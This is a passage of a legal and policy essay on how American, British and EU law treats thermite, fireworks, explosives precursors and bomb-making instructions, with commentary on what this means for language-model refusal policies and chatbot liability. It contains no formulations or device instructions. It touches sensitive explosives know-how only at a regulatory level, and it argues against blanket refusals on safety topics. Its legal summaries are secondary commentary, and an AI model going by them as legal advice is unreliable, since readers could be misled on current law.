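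Thermite's absence from ATF's list does not settle whether the law covers it, because ATF warns that the list is incomplete and that an unlisted material is still covered if it meets the general definition. Thermite could be argued to fall under the law because its reaction spreads by its own heat and the list includes pyrotechnic compositions. The argument against coverage is that the primary and common purpose of a welding charge is to join rails. This argument looks stronger for commercial welding charges, but a drum of loose powder with no stated use is harder to classify.

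No official source appears to settle whether thermite is an explosive under the 1970 Act. ATF does not seem to have published a ruling on it. PHMSA (2023), the federal regulator of hazardous materials transport, consulted ATF while studying thermite, but a transport class would not decide how the Act applies. If a language model's answer to an American user states flatly that thermite is or isn't a federally regulated explosive, the answer is more certain than the published law supports.

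### Rocket fuel in court

ATF's list can be challenged in court. Ammonium perchlorate composite propellant, the solid fuel in many hobby rockets, was on the first list in 1971. In 2000 two rocketry associations, Tripoli and the National Association of Rocketry, sued to have it removed, arguing that it burns and does not explode.

ATF counted a material as explosive if it either detonates or deflagrates. On appeal, the associations disputed whether their propellant deflagrates, but not the definition itself. In a December 2000 letter, ATF had cited rough speeds from a pyrotechnics textbook of more than a kilometre per second for detonation, metres per second for deflagration, and millimetres per second for ordinary burning. It then stated that the propellant deflagrates because it burns "much faster" than a candle or a forest fire.

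The appeal court's opinion of February 2006, published online by FindLaw as *Tripoli Rocketry Association v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*, rejected this reasoning. The judges asked whether "much faster" meant ten millimetres per second, a hundred or a thousand. ATF had set no threshold and had not produced a measured speed for the fuel as hobbyists use it. A reference work in ATF's own file gave speeds of about 4 to 102 millimetres per second for compounds containing the propellant. The fastest of these is about a tenth of the lowest speed in the range that ATF itself had cited.

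ATF also argued that safety manuals describe propellants as deflagrating and that this fuel is a propellant. The court replied that nothing in the record showed that all propellants burn at similar speeds. An expert's statement that the fuel can burn faster under pressure came too late because the lawsuit had already begun, and it also gave no standard. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical matters, but the judges said they could find no expertise to defer to.

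The judges sent the case back for ATF to explain itself and left the propellant listed as an explosive in the meantime. They did not rule that it was harmless, or even that it was not an explosive. In March 2009 the district court cancelled the listing. ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) said that nobody needed a federal licence or permit any longer for the propellant, or for motors containing nothing else. Igniters and several other rocket parts remained regulated.

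If ATF ever lists thermite by name, it can expect the same demand to say what makes a material explosive and to show, with data on thermite rather than on pyrotechnics in general, that thermite meets that standard. Developers who write refusal rules can make the same mistake ATF did. Thermite is an energetic material, and some energetic materials explode, but it does not follow that every question about thermite is a question about explosives.

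While the case was going on, ATF also wrote a long-standing exemption for small rocket motors into its regulations. The limit was 62.5 grams of propellant, a figure from a 1981 exemption for toys. ATF's *Commerce in Explosives* (2006) gives the reasons. Some 1.5 million people had bought small motors in 2004, and ATF had about 8,000 permit holders at the time. It could not have run background checks on the rest without neglecting more dangerous products, and it judged the small motors to be a relatively minor hazard. The limit therefore partly reflects how many applications ATF can process. That is a sensible reason for an agency to set a limit, but it makes the limit a poor guide to how dangerous a motor just above 62.5 grams is.

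### Fireworks categories in Europe

European Union law sorts finished fireworks by hazard and matches each category to a kind of user. Directive 2013/29/EU, adopted in 2013, covers pyrotechnic articles, which include fireworks, stage effects and the gas generators in car airbags.

| Category | Hazard and intended use | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Very low hazard and almost no noise, including indoor fireworks | Age 12 and over |
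| F2 | Low hazard, outdoors in confined areas | Age 16 and over |
| F3 | Medium hazard, outdoors in large open areas | Age 18 and over |
| F4 | High hazard, professional displays | Persons with specialist knowledge |
| T1 | Low-hazard stage effects | Age 18 and over |
| T2 | Other stage effects | Persons with specialist knowledge |
| P1 | Other low-hazard articles | Age 18 and over |
| P2 | Other articles that need expert handling | Persons with specialist knowledge |

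The ages are minimums, and member states can set higher ones. They can also restrict some categories further on grounds such as public order and safety, so a firework on sale in one country may be illegal in another. An independent body must assess each product before it goes on sale, and the label must include instructions and, where needed, a safe distance.

The directive defines "specialist knowledge" as a legal status. A person has it if a member state has authorised them to handle or use these articles on its territory. A chemistry professor who could explain every colour in a display would still need that authorisation. Authorised display operators may know little about what is inside the shells, since their job is to set them up, fire them at a safe distance and deal with the ones that fail.

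This matches the distinction between using a finished commercial product and knowing its formulation. The operator needs a lot of information about safe use and would be worse off if a model refused to discuss safety distances or misfires. Nothing in the directive suggests that the operator also needs a recipe.

### The Firefox case

American consumer-safety officials went further up the supply chain and acted against a seller of firework components. Firefox Enterprises, an internet retailer in Idaho, sold chemicals, cardboard tubes, end caps and fuses to people who made fireworks at home. The Consumer Product Safety Commission found that between November 1999 and May 2005 the company made hundreds of sales of components for M-80s, quarter-sticks and other banned fireworks. In December 2006 a federal court held that Firefox had broken the law on hazardous substances and the rules for shipping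 them, according to CPSC (2007).

In *United States v. Purrington* (2007), Judge Lynn Winmill permanently limited the fineness of the metal powders that Firefox could sell, the quantity of oxidiser that one customer could buy in a year, and the supply of fuse and tubes. The order allowed CPSC to inspect without warning and exempted customers with a relevant ATF explosives licence. Winmill refused Firefox's requests for other exemptions, which he saw as attempts to create loopholes. He also refused to let the order end after three years, because the company had gone back to breaking the law after an earlier injunction expired.

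Winmill admitted that the limits were a compromise. The government's expert had told him that no simple rule separates powders that can make an illegal firework from powders that cannot. Only a complete ban on sales would have stopped Firefox's customers from making illegal fireworks, and he thought he could lawfully have ordered such a ban. He instead chose limits that would stop most of the trade and leave the company in business.

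Firefox had argued that restricting tubes and fuses was pointless because "an artful shopper" could find them elsewhere. Winmill said that other sources might exist, but a court need not let the company make things easier. The argument is close to the one over republishing old patents, and his answer fits the idea of uplift, since a seller who gathers scattered parts in one place adds something even if every part is on sale somewhere. But his reasoning applied to a seller with hundreds of documented sales, and it would be a stretch to use it against anyone who mentions that fireworks contain metal powder.

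Later in 2007, a court fined United Nuclear Scientific Supplies, a New Mexico company that sold chemicals to amateurs, $7,500 and put it on three years' probation. CPSC's *New Mexico Company Fined Ordered To Stop Selling Illegal Fireworks Components* describes the case as part of the same programme.

### Chemistry at home and in school

Hobbyists saw these cases as an attack on a lawful pastime. *Will Amateur Fireworks Go Out With a Bang, or With a Whimper?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives their side. People could legally assemble fireworks for their own use at sites overseen by a federally licensed manufacturer, and Firefox's customers feared that the limits would make this impractical. This was plausible, since a hobbyist who loses a specialist supplier has fewer places to buy supplies, but it was a prediction made at the time of the ruling by people with an interest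 in the outcome. It does not show how many people gave up the hobby, or how many of those had been making legal fireworks.

Better evidence of a chilling effect comes from British schools, though it concerns rumours of bans more than enforcement. In 2005 the Royal Society of Chemistry commissioned *Surely that's banned?* (2005), a report by CLEAPSS, the school science safety service. The researchers sent questionnaires to a quarter of secondary schools in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, every secondary school in Scotland, and every local education authority. CLEAPSS's *Banned Chemicals and Other Myths 2025* (2025) says the questionnaires asked about 40 chemicals and procedures. The report found "significant misunderstandings" about what the law forbade, and the Association for Science Education's *Oh yes you can* warns that such myths may lead teachers to restrict good practical work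 needlessly. CLEAPSS still issues guidance on the subject twenty years later, which suggests that the myths persist.

Thermite is one subject of these rumours. *For stinks without kinks*, an article in the British teachers' magazine Tes, mentions it among the reactions that people commonly think are banned. The article recommends the demonstration partly because it teaches pupils how suitable precautions reduce a known risk. The belief in a ban is now partly right, since many older methods need a certificate, but the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Thermite in a flowerpot* offers teachers a newer method. A teacher who has heard only that thermite is illegal will not look for that method. A language model that refuses to discuss classroom thermite at all would spread the same mistake. It could instead explain the rule and refer the teacher to CLEAPSS for an approved method.

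Fear of the law is also only one reason for schools to drop a demonstration. Another is a lack of safety training and practical experience, which repealing explosives laws would not fix. NSTA, the American science teachers' association, cites a 2022 report that 35 per cent of science teachers had no safety training, and adds that remote teaching during the pandemic left students and new teachers with less practical experience.

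CPSC (2026) received reports of at least 15 deaths linked to fireworks in the United States in 2025, and estimates that hospital emergency departments treated 13,000 injuries. People aged 15 to 24 had the largest share of injuries, and burns to the hands, fingers and head were the most common. About 1,300 of the injuries involved sparklers, which parents give to small children. The totals mix shop-bought fireworks with illegal and home-made ones, so we cannot tell from them how many injuries the limits on Firefox prevented. Still, finished products can do a lot of harm to people who never mixed any chemicals, so advice on using them safely is worth giving freely.

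## Laws on bomb-making instructions since the 1970s

Licensing law doesn't stop people from reading about explosives, but American and British lawmakers have also tried to control the instructions themselves. The United States punishes people who share instructions intending them to be used for violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to use them that way. Britain punishes people for possessing some instructions without a reasonable excuse.

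### The manuals

In 1971 a New York publisher released *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which William Powell had begun writing as a teenager out of anger at the Vietnam War. It sold widely, and small presses then sold their own manuals by mail order. Powell later renounced the book and wanted it withdrawn, but the publisher owned the copyright and kept selling it.

American law covered little of this trade. A 1968 law made it a crime to teach people to make or use explosive or incendiary devices for a "civil disorder", meaning violence by a group of three or more. In 1972 an appeal court upheld the convictions of militants who had taught a class how to make explosives for what they called the coming revolution. The law was harder to apply to a publisher who sold a book to strangers. A separate secrecy law covered nuclear weapons, and in 1979 a judge used it to stop the magazine the *Progressive*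 from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government abandoned the case within months, after a newspaper printed similar material.

By the 1990s the manuals were on sale at gun shows and had begun to appear online. Reed (1996) argued in *Publishing Do-It-Yourself Munitions Books Increases the Risk of Terrorism* that the First Amendment protected the manuals but that they still endangered Americans.

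### The 1997 report

On 19 April 1995 a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Within hours someone posted directions for a similar bomb on the internet. That June Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to teach bomb-making, or distribute information about it, while intending or knowing that someone would use it to commit a crime. The Senate agreed unanimously, but negotiators from the two houses took her clause out of the final bill and told the Attorney General to study the subject instead. The study was to cover how easily the public could get such instructions, whether terrorists had used them and were likely to do so again, what existing law covered, whether new laws would help, and how much of this material the First Amendment protected.

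The Department of Justice (1997) replied that anyone who wanted instructions could easily find them. A cursory search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject, including books from underground presses and manuals for road builders, miners and farmers. A single website offered more than 110 texts. Even a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a judge's murderer described the bomb in detail, and a suspect in Kansas admitted building one from that description.

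The department had weaker evidence that the manuals caused harm. In at least 30 bombings and four attempts between 1985 and mid-1996, investigators had recovered instructions that suspects had taken from the internet, and they had found printed manuals in many other bombers' homes. But a bomber may own a manual without relying on it, and nobody had counted the owners who never built anything. The FBI reported that bombings had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but it had not tried to link the rise to the spread of manuals. The department admitted it had no data on how much of the rise the manuals explained.

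Its examples also show how unreliable the instructions could be. Two Massachusetts boys, aged 11 and 14, burned themselves badly at a kitchen stove while following directions from the internet. An online forum member complained that a recipe posted there had nearly blown his arms off. Bad instructions injure people who try them and spare some of the intended victims, so correcting them is a form of uplift.

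The department's lawyers then looked for gaps in the criminal law. A conspiracy conviction required proof of an agreement to commit a crime, and a conviction for aiding and abetting required proof that the helper wanted the crime to succeed and that somebody had committed it. A person who handed out instructions hoping for a bombing would therefore usually escape conviction if police stopped the bomber in time. A seller who knew exactly what a customer planned but did not care whether it succeeded would usually escape too.

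Closing those gaps meant restricting speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court case, the government may punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to provoke imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. Almost no book meets that test. The courts also rarely allow punishment for publishing true, lawfully obtained information, especially when it is already public. The department concluded that an outright ban on bomb manuals would almost certainly fail, especially since Congress did not want to ban encyclopedias or the training that explosives manufacturers give their customers.

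By contrast, helping a particular criminal can be a crime even when the help is only words. The department gave the example of an architecture professor who shows students the plans of a bank. The lesson is lawful, but if the professor gives the same plans to robbers to help them rob the bank, and they do, the professor is an accomplice, even if the plans came from a textbook or city hall. As with the export rule on defence services, a fact's public availability protects someone who publishes it generally but not someone who supplies it to further a crime.

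The department therefore proposed two offences, one based on the speaker's intent and the other on the speaker's knowledge of what a particular recipient intends. For the second, it considered requiring only "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient would commit a crime, but it preferred to require knowledge. Under the looser standard, publishers might stop selling to everyone for fear of how a jury would judge them in hindsight. If knowledge were required, a bookseller would have to turn away only customers who announced a criminal plan.

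Kent Greenawalt, a law professor whom the department quoted at length, thought even that might discourage people from sharing what they know whenever they sensed a modest chance of misuse, because they could not trust prosecutors and jurors to judge the odds as they had. The department thought a narrow law could overcome this objection, but called the matter "far from certain".

### Section 842(p)

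Congress adopted the proposal in 1999, with some changes, as part of a bill for the relief of a single company, the Kerr-McGee Corporation. The provision is now section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), by lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, analyzes the section element by element.

Both offences cover anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information about it "by any means", which includes the internet. The information can concern the subject "in whole or in part". The research service thought a court might extend this to advice on where to get ingredients or how to escape afterwards. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

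Under paragraph (2)(A), the speaker must intend someone to use the instruction for a federal crime of violence. The speaker doesn't need a particular recipient in mind, so the paragraph can apply to a website or a book, and no one has to commit the crime. An author who only foresees that some reader may misuse the text is not guilty. If foresight were enough, publishers of chemistry encyclopedias would be guilty too.

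Paragraph (2)(B) applies only if the speaker knows that the person receiving the instruction intends to commit a crime. It can apply even if the speaker is indifferent to the crime or regrets it. The Justice Department had expected that proving the speaker was aware of a "high probability" of this intent would be enough. That would usually cover a seller whose customer had described a plan to use the bomb in a crime.

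A federal crime of violence is one that involves force against a person or property, or that by its nature carries a substantial risk of such force. The Supreme Court has since found the second half of that definition too vague to use in immigration and firearms cases. The department had also wanted to cover state crimes that affect interstate commerce, but Congress left them out.

The section plainly covers instructions for making a thermite grenade, because the grenade is a destructive device. A thermite welding kit is not, and it is less certain whether the section covers instructions for the mixture alone. The definition of "explosive" includes mixtures of fuel and oxidiser that may explode when ignited, so a prosecutor would have to prove that thermite, which mostly melts and burns, meets that description. Even then, a teacher or welder who explains a formulation commits no offence without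 the required intent or knowledge.

### Sherman Austin and later defendants

Sherman Austin ran Raise the Fist, an anarchist website, from California. He pleaded guilty under the intent paragraph in 2003, at age 20, according to CounterPunch's *The Strange and Tragic Case of Sherman Martin Austin* (2003), a sympathetic commentary. HITB's *Anarchist Web Site Lands Man in Jail* (2003) reported that he admitted posting links to bomb-making sites so that people could build bombs and use them at demonstrations against international trade. At sentencing, he told the judge that he "wasn't really thinking" and would be devastated if anyone used the information to hurt people. The judge gave him a year in prison, more than the prosecutor had recommended.

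Austin's supporters considered the prosecution political. Goodman (2003), in *The U.S. Government Wanted 'To Make An Example Out of Me'*, reported that someone else had posted the bomb-making information on his site. Because Austin pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether a young man who hosted or linked to another person's text wanted bombings to happen, and no appeal court ruled on whether the First Amendment allows punishment for a general posting to strangers. *Austin* shows that prosecutors will apply the intent paragraph to a website, but it is a weak authority on how far the paragraph can lawfully go.

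Teaching individuals has brought far longer sentences. In 2023, a jury convicted Christopher Arthur, a North Carolina veteran who sold manuals and videos on wartime tactics. He had taught someone to make bombs meant to kill federal officers. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, according to AP's *Man Sentenced To 25 Years For Teaching Bomb-Making To Person Targeting Authorities*, a term that also covered illegal weapons found on his farm. In Texas, Beau Merryman, aged 21, pleaded guilty in 2021 to distributing information on explosives and destructive devices and received 41 months, the Department of Justice announced.

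### Britain's section 58

In Britain, *Terrorism Act 2000, Section 58* (2000) makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, even if the person never shares it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused had any terrorist purpose. Since 2019, viewing such material online has also been an offence, and the maximum sentence has risen from 10 years to 15. The accused has a defence if they had a "reasonable excuse".

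In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal narrowed section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which read literally would cover a street map. Prosecutors had charged a man over an al-Qaeda training manual and two religious and political texts. The court held that a document must be likely to give practical help, not merely encourage terrorism, and must be suspicious enough on its face to call for an explanation. It rejected the prosecution's argument that a London street atlas would qualify if its owner meant to give it to a bomber.

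*R v K* interpreted "reasonable excuse" much more broadly, accepting any purpose other than helping terrorism, even a criminal one. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overruled that part a year later in *R v G; R v J* (2009), pointing out that it would have excused a burglar who had plans of the Home Secretary's security system in order to steal her jewellery. G, a prisoner with schizophrenia, said he had collected the material to "wind up" prison officers. The Lords held that an excuse has to be objectively reasonable, and that neither his wish to annoy the officers nor his illness made his conduct reasonable.

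Prosecutors must now prove that the accused had control of the record, knew it was there and knew what kind of information it held. If the accused produces evidence of an excuse, prosecutors must either disprove it beyond reasonable doubt or persuade the jury that it was unreasonable even if true. Jurors may consider the accused's age, background, associates and way of life, and how long they kept the material. No prosecution can start without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

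J was Pa Monde Jobe, a Gambian arrested in Birmingham with a large collection of extremist files. He pleaded guilty, then withdrew the plea when *R v K* seemed to give him a defence. After the Lords took that defence away, he pleaded guilty again because the test was so open that he could not predict what a jury would think reasonable. In *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint that the law was too vague. It said that new offences are always somewhat uncertain until courts interpret them, and that the Lords had now done so clearly.

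A good purpose can still excuse having information covered by section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. In *R v AY* (2010), the Court of Appeal gave the examples of a researcher writing a thesis on guerrilla warfare and a bomb-disposal expert preparing to teach others. It agreed with the prosecution that the more dangerous the information, the harder it will be to excuse having it. In 2019, Parliament added journalism and academic research to the section as reasonable excuses, but not curiosity. Amateurs like Chez Copeland, whom prosecutors charged with possessing information as well as explosives, have to persuade a jury that their excuse is reasonable.

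The practical-usefulness test protects most writing about thermite. According to *R v AY*, the information must be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". This excludes the reaction equation, a safety sheet and a guide to inspecting rail welds, but covers a design for an incendiary bomb. A formulation may or may not be covered, depending on the rest of the document.

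In *R v Amjad* (2016), the Court of Appeal upheld Adeel Amjad's conviction and suspended sentence over a handwritten list of fitness exercises that police had found in his home. The list was headed as training for a holy warrior. Amjad said a man at a sports centre had given it to him to help him lose weight, but prosecutors showed that a nearly identical list appeared online under the name of a reputed terrorist. The decision is hard to reconcile with the rule in *R v K* that outside evidence cannot make an innocent-looking document illegal. If judges applied the reasoning in *Amjad* to chemistry, a harmless paragraph in a metallurgy textbook might become suspect once someone had copied it into a terrorist manual, although it would teach the reader nothing more.

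### Volokh on crime-facilitating speech

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, treated bomb manuals as one example of what he called crime-facilitating speech, meaning any communication that, intentionally or not, gives information that makes it easier or safer for some people to commit crimes or get away with them. Stanford CIS (2004), announcing a talk of his on the subject, noted that the Supreme Court had never directly addressed the issue.

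The definition covers much ordinary writing. Volokh's examples in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) include textbooks, crime novels, articles on computer security flaws, and newspaper reports that name a witness. He calls most of these dual-use because they serve lawful readers as well as criminals. Lawful readers use them to do their work, take part in public debate, or satisfy their curiosity, which he considers valuable in itself.

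He then tests several ways to separate the speech that the law may punish from the rest. Four of them bear on thermite.

| Factor | A metallurgy text on the aluminothermic process | Instructions for a thermite weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use value | High. Students, welders and alloy makers all need it | Low, though bomb-disposal staff and some researchers have a use for it |
| Speaker's knowledge | The author knows only that an unknown reader might misuse it | The same for a published manual, but far more serious if the speaker knows what a particular reader plans |
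| How specific it is | Explains a process in general, and may discuss the make-up of alloys | Brings the reader close to a working device |
| Gravity of the harm | Slight, because the text leaves most of a weapon's design unsolved | Deaths, severe burns and destroyed buildings, but nothing near the scale of a nuclear attack |

The metallurgy text does well on all four. The result for the weapon instructions is less clear, because Volokh would protect crime-facilitating speech in general, with three narrow exceptions. Princeton CITP's *Recommended Reading* describes the first, which covers speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime. The second covers information with almost no lawful use, such as other people's passwords, and the third covers information that could lead to extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a deadly plague. A thermite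 bomb can kill many people, but not on that scale, so a published manual on thermite weapons might keep its protection unless a court decided that it had almost no lawful use.

Volokh is also wary of punishing speakers for their purpose, because purpose is hard to prove and dangerous to guess at. Identical instructions pose the same danger to the public whether their author hopes for bombings or royalties. This objection applies to the intent paragraph of section 842(p), which was used against Austin. His Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* treats the knowledge paragraph separately, as a rule about instructing individuals. That paragraph closely matches his first exception.

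His analysis sets limits on government, so a private company can still choose not to supply material that the government may not ban. A bookshop can decline to stock a weapons manual that the First Amendment protects, and a language model's developer can likewise withhold instructions that no law forbids it to give.

### Whether these laws reach a chatbot

Congress had websites in mind when it passed section 842(p). Since then attackers have consulted chatbots, and courts may have to decide who is responsible for the answers. A language model is not a person under the law, so the possible defendants are its user, its developer and anyone who offers it to the public. The Congressional Research Service explains that "any person" in the section includes companies, which can be fined up to $500,000.

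The intent paragraph is unlikely to apply to a developer that trains its model to refuse such requests, but it could apply to someone who adapts a model to help bombers.

The knowledge paragraph is harder to apply to a company that runs a chatbot. Suppose a user tells the chatbot that he wants to burn down an occupied building, and it explains how to make an incendiary device. A shop assistant who gave the same explanation would probably be guilty. But courts usually base a company's knowledge on what its employees know, and perhaps none of them has seen the conversation. The company knows that some of its millions of users are dangerous, but that doesn't amount to knowing what this one intends. A prosecutor would have a better case if staff had reviewed the account after an automated warning and left it open. This gives a careless company a reason not to review accounts, although American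 courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

British law has a lower threshold in one respect, because recklessness about helping terrorism is enough under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006. That section, which the judges quoted in *R v K*, covers a person who "provides a service to others" that enables them to read a terrorist publication. The text must still be something that readers would understand as meant wholly or mainly to be useful for terrorism. Full instructions for an attack, written for a user who had announced one, might qualify, but an explanation of rail welding would not. Users also face a risk, because someone in Britain who obtains weapon instructions from a chatbot has probably collected or viewed them within the meaning of section 58.

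Victims can also sue, and they need less proof than a prosecutor does. American courts have generally refused to hold publishers liable when readers are harmed by following published instructions. The main exception is *Rice v. Paladin*, a 1997 appeal over a manual for contract killers, whose publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. It is unclear whether chatbot companies have the same protection. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and allowed claims that the product was defective to proceed. The case did not involve weapons, but if other courts follow the ruling, a company could be liable for dangerous instructions because its product was badly designed, regardless of what it knew about the user.

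A chatbot also blurs the distinction between publishing and instructing, on which most of the American law depends. It answers one person at a time, as a teacher does, and can adapt the answer to that person's plans, but it serves as many strangers as a publisher and usually has as little information about them. The knowledge paragraph is a good model for refusing a user who reveals a plan to hurt someone, even if the same facts are available in libraries. It is little help when a user doesn't state a purpose, because it would let a model give full weapon instructions to anyone who didn't explain why they wanted them.

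## Rules on explosives precursors since 2005

In March 2004 bombers killed more than 190 people on commuter trains in Madrid with dynamite stolen from a mine. Governments knew how to respond to such thefts, with safer storage and better records. In July 2005 four men killed 52 people in London with explosives they had made from chemicals on open sale. They never dealt with a licensed manufacturer, store or dealer, so explosives licensing gave the authorities no chance to notice them.

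Laws on bomb-making instructions offered little help. The US Department of Justice had found in 1997 that the texts were easy to get, and nobody could withdraw them from circulation. But a reader still has to obtain the ingredients, and a seller can ask questions, refuse the sale or call the police. European governments therefore turned to controlling explosives precursors, chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also make into explosives.

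### The first European regulation

The EU made precursors a priority in a 2008 action plan and then set up a standing committee of national experts, chemical companies and retailers, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018). The Commission proposed a law in 2010. While Parliament and the member states were considering it, a car bomb filled with home-made explosive killed eight people in Oslo. The EU adopted Regulation 98/2013 in January 2013, and it began to apply in September 2014.

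The regulation barred private buyers from getting seven chemicals above set concentrations and required sellers to report suspicious sales of these and several others. But each member state could make exceptions by licensing private buyers or, for some chemicals, only registering them, so the rules varied a good deal from country to country.

Terrorists continued to use home-made explosives after the regulation began to apply. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists five such attacks between 2015 and 2019, in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon. The EU replaced the regulation with a stricter one, which has applied since February 2021.

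### Two tiers of chemicals

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) divides precursors into restricted and reportable tiers of nine substances each. It added sulphuric acid and ammonium nitrate to the restricted tier, as the news service EUbusiness noted.

| | Restricted tier | Reportable tier |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Sulphuric acid, hydrogen peroxide, ammonium nitrate | Acetone, powders of aluminium and magnesium |
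| Private buyers | May buy up to a concentration limit, and above it only with a licence, where one is available | May buy |
| What the seller considers | The licence and identity of a private buyer, or the identity, trade and intended use of a business | Whether anything about the sale is suspicious |
| Suspicious sales and significant thefts | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |

Some restricted chemicals have a second, higher limit. For sulphuric acid, the limits are 15 and 40 per cent by weight. Anyone may buy a solution of 15 per cent or weaker, a country may license private buyers for solutions between the two limits, and no private person may have anything stronger. The duty to report suspicious sales applies at every concentration.

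The regulation gives three criteria for deciding which measures suit a chemical: how much of a threat it poses, how much of it is traded, and whether a weaker version would still do its ordinary job while being much less useful to a bomber. The third criterion explains why concentration limits suit some chemicals better than others. A cleaning product may still work when diluted, but a limit is of little use if ordinary buyers need the chemical pure.

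Adding a chemical to the reportable tier is easier than adding one to the restricted tier. The Commission can make a chemical reportable unless Parliament or the member states object within two months, and in an emergency the change takes effect at once. It can adjust concentration limits the same way, but adding a chemical to the restricted tier requires new legislation. A member state that sees a danger sooner can restrict a chemical on its own territory, though the Commission may order it to stop. This arrangement makes sense because demanding some unnecessary attention from sellers does less harm than taking a product away from everybody who uses it.

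### Licences and professional users

Member states may choose whether to license private buyers. On the Commission's list, sixteen of the 27 have a prohibition and eight have some form of licensing, which covers one substance in Portugal and four in Sweden. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain name the national law but not the approach it takes. No country may issue licences for five of the nine restricted chemicals, including ammonium nitrate. The regulation's reason for four of these, all chlorates or perchlorates, is that private people have no legitimate use for them at the restricted strengths.

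Where licences exist, officials must consider whether the applicant has a demonstrable need, whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the use is legitimate. A licence lasts three years at most.

This test is harder to meet than the one in *Copeland*, where the UK Supreme Court let a jury consider whether curiosity was a lawful purpose. A licence applicant who is curious about a chemical may struggle to show a need for it, especially if a weaker solution would satisfy the curiosity. The licensing official also decides before the applicant has the chemical, and a refusal prevents an experiment rather than sending someone to prison for years, so it is reasonable for the official to require more than a lawful purpose.

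Professional users, who include farmers as well as companies, do not need a licence under the regulation. Public bodies such as schools can presumably qualify too. Whether someone counts as a professional user depends on why they want the chemical. A metallurgist who buys a restricted chemical for the laboratory is a professional user, but counts as a member of the public when buying it for a weekend project. The regulation expressly applies the same distinction to the staff of chemical suppliers who use precursors in their own time.

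Before supplying a restricted chemical to a professional, the seller must ask for proof of identity, the company's name, address and tax or registration number, and the intended use, and then judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. The seller must keep the answers for 18 months so that inspectors and police can see them. The seller need not repeat the checks for a regular customer if it has made them within the past year and the new order is much like the earlier ones.

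The seller therefore checks a claimed profession against documents and the order itself. When a chatbot user says "I'm a chemist", nobody has made these checks, although some developers now approximate them with account-based access. The European rule is a good precedent for treating professionals differently once someone has checked who they are, but it gives little support for a model changing its answer because of an unsupported claim.

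### Reports of suspicious sales

A transaction is suspicious if, after considering all the relevant factors, there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone intends the chemical for illegal explosives. One sign the regulation mentions is that the customer cannot plausibly explain what the chemical is for. The duty covers sales to professionals and other sellers as well as to the public, so it still applies after a buyer passes the identity check.

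A seller may refuse a suspicious sale but must report it either way, with the customer's identity if possible and the details that caused concern. Every member state runs a contact point that takes reports day and night. A shop assistant with a vague but reasonable worry can therefore report it without deciding whether the customer is a terrorist, and the people who receive the report can compare it with others.

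Online marketplaces have lighter duties. A marketplace that only connects buyers and sellers doesn't have to check licences, but it must help its sellers comply, have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and report the ones it finds. Under the regulation, it has no general duty to monitor users, and it is not liable for a transaction it misses if it has proper procedures. Lawmakers recognised that a company handling huge numbers of transactions will miss some.

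Reporting can also harm innocent buyers. The regulation states that passing on personal data interferes with the right to privacy. A customer whose awkward answer worries a shop assistant may end up in a police database, and the regulation does not require the seller to tell the customer about the report.

### Aluminium powder and iron oxide

The 2013 regulation originally left out metal powders of the kind used in thermite. The Commission added aluminium and magnesium powders to the reportable tier in 2017, and the 2019 regulation kept them there. Iron oxide and copper oxide, the oxides in the most familiar thermites, are in neither tier.

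An artist doesn't need a licence to buy aluminium powder for a sculpture's metallic finish, but the shop's staff should know that the regulation covers the powder and consider the order with that in mind. If the artist's explanation makes sense and nothing else is odd, the sale goes ahead. The shop has to report an order when the customer's explanation makes no sense and the circumstances as a whole give reasonable grounds for suspicion.

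There are good reasons to leave the oxides out. Iron oxide is the main component of rust, and manufacturers use it to colour paint, concrete and cosmetics. Asking every seller of these products to watch for suspicious buyers would create a lot of work and produce few useful reports. The regulation is also about explosives, and its lists follow the chemicals that people have used to make explosives at home. The Commission was probably not thinking of thermite when it added metal powders.

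A seller has to report a sale if the buyer seems to want the chemical for illegal explosives, but the regulation doesn't define "explosives". If a customer announced a plan to make thermite and burn down a warehouse, a lawyer could argue over whether the seller was strictly required to report it, though a sensible shopkeeper would call the police anyway.

The regulation does not restrict what anyone may say, read or teach about these chemicals, and it depends on spreading some knowledge about them. The EU printed both lists in its Official Journal, suppliers must tell the next company in the chain about the restrictions, and shops must instruct their staff. Would-be bombers can read the lists too, but lawmakers evidently thought it worse to leave shopkeepers ignorant than to confirm to criminals that a chemical has a dangerous use.

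A language model can follow the same reasoning. It should be able to tell a hardware shop which tier aluminium powder is in, what its staff must do and who to call. Refusing because the question contains the word "explosives" would make the regulation less effective. The shop does not need to know how to turn the chemical into a weapon, and the regulation does not explain it.

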